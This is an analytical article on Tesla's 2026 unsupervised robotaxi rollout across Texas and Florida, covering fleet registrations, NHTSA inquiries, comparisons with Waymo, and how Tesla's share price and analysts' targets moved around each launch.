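On Saturday 18 April, Tesla began carrying passengers in Dallas and Houston with no monitor in the car, its first unsupervised rides outside Austin. In early June it had only three such cars in Dallas and six in Houston, according to Quartz (2026), which took the figures from Electrek.

In January Tesla had named seven cities it planned to enter by the end of June, but it reached only Dallas and Houston in time. Miami followed on 3 July, and Orlando and Tampa on 21 July. The other two, Phoenix and Las Vegas, still had no service by early December. Tesla also started service in two cities that were not on the list, Fort Worth on 2 November and San Antonio on 9 November.

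Tesla fell further short of Musk's own forecast. He had told investors to expect fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the United States by the end of the year. About one in six Americans live in Texas and Florida, and Tesla served only small parts of most of its cities there. Its Tampa Bay service area covered 24 square miles.

### From a few cars to the whole Austin fleet

On 20 August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that Tesla's whole Austin fleet appeared to be driving without monitors. A casual reader of the January headlines might have thought this was already the case. The evidence was two weeks of data that Ethan McKanna of Robotaxi Tracker had described to The Verge, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story.

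Cybercabs began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September and in Dallas on 19 November. By then Tesla was running its unsupervised service 24 hours a day in all eight of its Texas and Florida markets. Every car in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a safety driver.

Unsupervised Teslas had driven more than 3.3 million miles by October. Dallas accounted for 608,130 of those miles up to 18 October, second only to Austin, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), which took the number from Tesla's first Robotaxi safety report. At an assumed $3 a mile, 3.3 million miles would bring in about $10 million, which is what Tesla as a whole took in every 55 minutes in 2025. The cars were still driving a lot more than in January, when two or three operated in one part of one city.

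Waymo was far ahead of Tesla, reporting in October more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 American cities. Assuming an average ride of five miles, Waymo's passengers travel Tesla's nine-month total distance in about nine days.

But Waymo's growth may have slowed. In June, Quartz gave the same figure of more than 500,000 rides a week, and Waymo was aiming for a million by the end of the year. According to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *Robotaxi临界点争议升级 特斯拉规模扩张获华尔街看好* (2026), California's regulator barred Waymo's cars from motorways over safety problems such as driving into construction zones, and Waymo then stopped using motorways across the country until it could update its software.

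### Why 1,958 registered cars are not 1,958 taxis

The number of Tesla robotaxis on the Texas register grew nearly fivefold in three months:

| Date | Cybercabs | Model Ys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | 45 | about 375 | about 420 |
| 21 October | 449 | 362 | 811 |
| 17 November | 773 | 734 | 1,507 |
| 4 December | 1,224 | 734 | 1,958 |

Tesla first passed Waymo on this register on 10 November. After a week in which the lead changed, Tesla had 1,507 cars to Waymo's 1,321.

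The register lists cars that a company may operate without a driver. IT之家 pointed out that it doesn't show where a car will operate or whether it has carried passengers. Tesla also adds cars in large batches, including 200 Cybercabs on 17 November. The weekend before, someone had filmed more than 50 Cybercabs in a Dallas car park, with a transporter nearby carrying more. Tesla hadn't yet opened Cybercab rides in Dallas, so those cars can't have been carrying the public there.

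Riders' own records give a better idea than registrations of how many cars were in use. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, compared the two on 29 November. Tesla had just registered 285 Cybercabs in a single day, taking the total to 1,107, and riders had logged 518 of them, or 47%. That count probably misses some working cars that nobody logged, but it may also include cars no longer in use, such as one logged in September that has been in a workshop since October.

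If 47% of all the registered cars were working on 4 December, Tesla had about 920 active robotaxis in Texas. The share may be higher for the Model Ys, because Tesla had registered no new ones for weeks and had time to put the existing ones to work. Cars in Florida and the Bay Area would add to the total.

Tesla probably came close to Morgan Stanley's forecast of 1,000 robotaxis by the end of 2026, and may well have beaten it. Tesla also did something harder than the bank had forecast, since the bank was counting cars with employees aboard and most of Tesla's robotaxis had none by December.

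Nearly all of this growth came after August. In July, Gary Black had counted only about 40 Teslas running without monitors. Quartz, citing Electrek, reported that Musk had said a large expansion would have to wait for version 15 of the driving software, a rebuild from scratch. Electrek took this to mean no meaningful growth until late 2026 or early 2027, and its timing was roughly right.

### The federal inquiries

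On 3 September, the Cybercab's first day of paid rides, the road safety regulator NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification for the car, which has no steering wheel or pedals. American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards.

This is the most important inquiry for investors. Cybercabs made up 63% of Tesla's registered Texas fleet in December. If the regulator rejected the certification, Tesla might have to stop using them until it changed the design or won an exemption. The argument that Tesla's costs will fall below Waymo's also rests largely on this cheap, purpose-built car.

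On 9 October NHTSA opened a second file, on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The evidence was thin, with three videos and four incidents, and no crashes or injuries. Waymo had a worse record around schools. In late 2025 an Austin school district reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times, and Waymo recalled its software.

By June, Waymo had reported 75 crashes in Austin since its service began, compared with 17 for Tesla and 20 for Avride, a smaller rival, according to Quartz. These totals are a poor guide to which cars are safer, because Waymo had about 300 cars in the city and Tesla about 50, and Tesla's count comes mostly from cars with a monitor to prevent crashes.

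### What the shares did at each launch

Tesla's shares mostly didn't rise again as the company expanded, although one might expect them to if investors bought on 22 January because they thought Tesla would expand.

| Launch | Tesla's shares | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas and Houston, Saturday 18 April | −2.0% on Monday | First-quarter results due that week |
| Unsupervised cars across all of Austin, 3 June | −6.6% on 5 June, then +4.8% on 8 June | Technology shares fell and rebounded, JPMorgan upgrade |
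| Miami, 3 July | US markets closed | Independence Day holiday |
| Orlando and Tampa, 21 July | −14.5% on 23 July | Profit below forecasts, caution about adding cars |
| Cybercab in Austin, 3 September | Fell after the audit became public | NHTSA audit |
| Fort Worth, 2 November | About −5% before trading on 4 November | Midterm elections |
| San Antonio, 9 November | +5.5% during trading | Growth shares rebounded |

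The figure for the April fall comes from Stock Alarm's daily prices. Tesla's shares had already gained 17% between 8 April and the Friday before the launch. Some investors may have bought in anticipation of the launch, but they may equally have bought for other reasons.

Only the rise on the day of the San Antonio launch fits the idea that expansion lifted Tesla's share price, and it is weak evidence. Tesla traded at $378.05, up from $358.22 at the previous close, according to Hupp (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ:TSLA) Stock Jumps 5.5%*. Hupp also listed a rebound in growth shares and a report that the number of paying FSD customers had risen 67% in a year. Tesla's sales in China had reportedly dropped to their lowest since July 2022. The shares had lost 11% the previous Thursday, and even after the rise they were below their level before that fall.

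Two other days have a more convincing link to self-driving, though neither involved a new city. On a Monday in late June, Tesla closed up 8.5% at $411.84 after an update to its driving software, according to iTiger's *Tesla's Stock Rips Higher After a Long-awaited Update to Self-driving Technology* (2026), a repost of a MarketWatch story. It was the biggest one-day gain since April 2025 and came while Tesla faced a lawsuit and federal investigations over a crash. On 21 August, the day after news that the Austin fleet seemed to be wholly unsupervised, the shares rose 5.1% to $362.86, according to *Tesla Inc. (TSLA) — Price History*. Nevada had also just cleared Tesla, Uber and Waymo to run thousands of robotaxis there.

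It would make sense for investors to care more about better software than about new cities. Better software raises the value of every Tesla that can run it, including customers' cars, while San Antonio adds one market for software that investors have already seen working elsewhere. But two days are weak evidence for this, and Tesla shares move 5% fairly often.

### The June rise and the launch that wasn't new

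Barchart reported that Tesla shares rose 5.5% on Monday 8 June, after the company launched unsupervised robotaxi service in Austin on 6 June. It called the launch "the milestone Tesla's valuation has been making a long-dated bet on", although Tesla had already begun unsupervised rides there on 22 January.

Tesla announced the expansion on Wednesday 3 June. Its Robotaxi account posted "Unsupervised Robotaxi now in the entire Austin Metro area", as quoted in the Reuters report *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (Babu, 2026). Until then Tesla had kept its unsupervised cars to a small part of South Austin. They could now go to the airport, Tesla's factory and suburbs such as Pflugerville, and use the I-35 motorway. Anyone who read only the Reuters headline could have mistaken the expansion for a first launch.

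The number of unsupervised Teslas in Austin had fallen from 27 on 13 May to 20 on 3 June, according to Robotaxi Tracker figures cited in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service To Whole Austin Metro Area* (2026). CleanTechnica expected longer waits if Tesla didn't add cars, and Babu reported that customers were sometimes already waiting more than 30 minutes. The larger service area is still some evidence of progress, because the software has to cope with more kinds of road, including motorways.

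The dates don't fit Barchart's explanation either. Investors had two full trading days to react to the announcement before the weekend, and Tesla fell 6.6% on the second, Friday 5 June. By late Monday the shares had eased to $409.76, up 4.8% on the day. They had been at about $419 before Friday's fall, so the supposed launch rally had not made up that loss.

A rebound explains Monday's rise better. On Friday a strong US jobs report raised fears about interest rates, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 4.2%. Roshan (2026) reported in *Tesla stock rebounds 3% after Friday's brutal selloff* that the market was recovering on Monday morning. The S&P 500 was up 0.7%, which at Tesla's beta of 1.74 predicts a gain of 1.2%. That leaves an abnormal return of 3.6%, or about 1.2 standard deviations, similar to the one on 22 January.

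Roshan didn't mention robotaxis, but gave several other possible explanations for the rest. Tesla's retail sales in China had risen 22.5% in May, after two months of decline. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, was about to list its shares, and bettors on the prediction market Kalshi saw a 50% chance that it would merge with Tesla before May 2027. JPMorgan had upgraded Tesla on the Friday, though the shares still fell that day.

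### A bigger fleet and a lower price

On 13 May, with 39 unsupervised Teslas on the road in all of Texas, the shares closed at $445.27, less than 1% below their price on 22 January. On 9 November, with about 1,300 robotaxis on the state's register, they traded at $378.05, 16% below the January price. Black had written in February that Tesla could reach $500 if it had hundreds of cars without monitors in new cities. By November Tesla was at least close to meeting that condition, but its shares were $122 below $500.

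A fall of 16% is ordinary for a share as volatile as Tesla, so the price alone doesn't show that the robotaxis disappointed investors. Tesla's volatility of 46.7% a year works out at about 42% over nine and a half months, which makes the fall only 0.4 standard deviations. By 13 November a fund that tracks the S&P 500 was up 10.6% for the year, so Tesla was lagging it by about 26 percentage points, but even that gap is only 0.6 standard deviations.

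Some of the individual falls have identifiable causes. The largest, a 14.5% drop on 23 July, was partly due to weak profit. Without that drop, the November price would have been about $442, almost level with January, though this comparison is slightly unfair because leaving out the 8.5% gain in June would lower the price. The shares fell 26% over July as a whole, so the month's other trading days took off another 13% or so.

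Tesla's results in October beat forecasts, but revenue from cars, still its main business, fell.

Tesla also planned to spend much more. In January it had announced a budget of more than $20 billion for 2026. In November it added a €3 billion expansion of its Berlin factory, where it hopes to build up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029. Such plans could raise or lower the share price, because investors who believe robotaxis will be profitable should welcome them, while those who doubt it may see them as wasted money.

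The wider market affected Tesla's share price most in early November. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 3 November elections, and Tesla's shares were down about 5% before the market opened the next day. Moadel (2026), in *SpaceX Declines 6%, Tesla Falls 5%*, attributed the fall to political risk, including the risk to a merger with SpaceX. On 5 November, the shares fell another $41.50 to close at $343.69 (EconoTimes, *Tesla Closes at $343.69 After Losing $41.50 on Thursday*, 2026).

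MarketWatch's *The 'Musk selloff' deepens* (2026) emphasised Musk's politics in explaining the second fall. He had given more than $445 million in the election cycle, mostly to help Republicans. But the Nasdaq-100 index fell 6.4% that day, its worst since March 2020, as investors worried that newly elected politicians would block data centres. Assuming Tesla's shares usually move one and a half times as much as that index, the market's fall alone would have lowered them by 9.6%. They fell 10.8%, so Musk's politics may explain the remaining percentage point or so.

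None of this had anything to do with Fort Worth, where Tesla had opened three days before.

Tesla's share price already reflected hopes for its expansion. A shareholder who wants 8% a year needs the price to rise even when everything goes to plan. Starting from $449.36, it should have reached about $478 by 9 November. Morgan Stanley's target of $415 at the end of January had assumed 1,000 robotaxis by the end of the year, so when Tesla roughly achieved that, the bank had no new reason to value the shares more highly. By the same reasoning, a delay should lower the price. In October, Electrek reported that Tesla now expected to let owners' cars drive unsupervised only in the second quarter of 2027, and only inside its Robotaxi areas. This delay was important because FSD and other services were the largest part of Morgan Stanley's valuation.

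The two-outcome formula used earlier for the January rise shows how hard these causes are to separate. With $600 for success and $175 for failure, a price of $378 implies a 48% chance of success, down from 65% on 22 January. It would be odd for investors to lose that much confidence while Tesla went from three unsupervised cars to about a thousand. But the price also fits an unchanged 65% chance if success is now worth $530 and failure $100. Weaker car profits or a longer wait for the payoff would lower both values. This explanation seems more natural, though the formula cannot confirm it.

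### SpaceX and the price in December

The shares then recovered, and by 2 December they had climbed above a level where they had stalled in early November. *Tesla* (2026), a German market report, listed robotaxi news among the reasons. MarketWatch's figures for the two-day loss after the election imply a price of roughly $400 to $410 just before the loss. If the shares had stalled at about that price, they were still about a tenth below their 22 January price on 2 December. They fell 1.3% before the market opened on 4 December as technology shares weakened, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Falls 1.3% as U.S. Futures Move Lower and Technology Shares Weaken* (2026).

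By then Tesla's share price also reflected the prospect of a merger with SpaceX, which had little to do with self-driving. Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December ended without the merger agreement that some investors had hoped for, according to *Tesla Hauptversammlung* (2026). On Monday 7 December the two companies announced that they had ended their talks after failing to agree on a price. Tesla's shares were down 8.7% before the New York market opened, according to Inquisitr's *Tesla shares fall 8.7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX merger talks end* (2026).

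On a share price of about $400, that is a loss of $35, about twice Tesla's gain on the day of the first unsupervised rides. Some of the recovery in late November may therefore have come from hopes of a deal, so a comparison of Tesla's share price in January and early December partly reflects the merger.

### How analysts changed their minds

JPMorgan changed its view the most. It had advised clients since July 2023 to hold less Tesla stock than usual, and on 5 June it upgraded the stock to neutral and raised its price target from $145 to $475. The upgrade came two days after the Austin announcement, but analyst Rajat Gupta gave other reasons. He thought investors underrated how Tesla's businesses help each other, for example by letting the company test Optimus in its own car factories, Roshan reported. He did not expect profits to rise sharply until 2028.

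The old $145 target had been hard to defend with the shares near $400, so the upgrade was partly an admission that the old view had failed. Gupta soon cut his $475 target. Google listed it as $415 on 2 October, and he later raised it to $430.

By November JPMorgan attributed about 40% of Tesla's value to robotaxis, or $172 of the $430. Morgan Stanley had valued them at $125 in January. According to 中财网, JPMorgan estimated that Tesla already drove half of the autonomous miles in Austin, and expected it to match Waymo's driverless miles nationwide in 2027.

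Tesla could supply enough cars for that forecast, though it sounds extreme given the company's record. Its unsupervised cars had averaged about 86,000 miles a week up to October, against roughly 2.5 million for Waymo, assuming five miles a ride. Matching Waymo's mileage would take about 3,600 cars driving 100 miles a day. Tesla had more than half that many registered in Texas by December and could build the rest in a day. The forecast therefore depends on whether Tesla will trust its software with that many cars, whether enough people want the rides, and how much Waymo grows in the meantime.

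Barclays also upgraded Tesla, citing its quick expansion in Austin. In October 2024 the bank's analysts had complained that Tesla gave no data on whether its software was improving, so cars without monitors may have been the kind of evidence they wanted. Morgan Stanley liked Tesla's plan to sell Cybercabs to individuals for about $30,000 plus a monthly subscription. Tesla began delivering the cars to selected customers in November.

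UBS set its price target for Tesla at $430, double its June 2025 target of $215. ARK Invest, whose targets are usually much higher, raised its own to $4,400, from $2,600 for 2029. It expected robotaxis to be the main source of Tesla's value by 2031.

These changes nearly cancel out in the average. The 25 analysts Google listed in the autumn had an average target of $391.40, compared with the Wall Street average of $389.52 that Morgan Stanley gave at the end of January. Twelve of the 25, or 48%, recommended buying, up from 41%, though the two groups of analysts may not be the same. The average target was 13% below the share price in January and 6% above it in the autumn, almost entirely because the share price had fallen.
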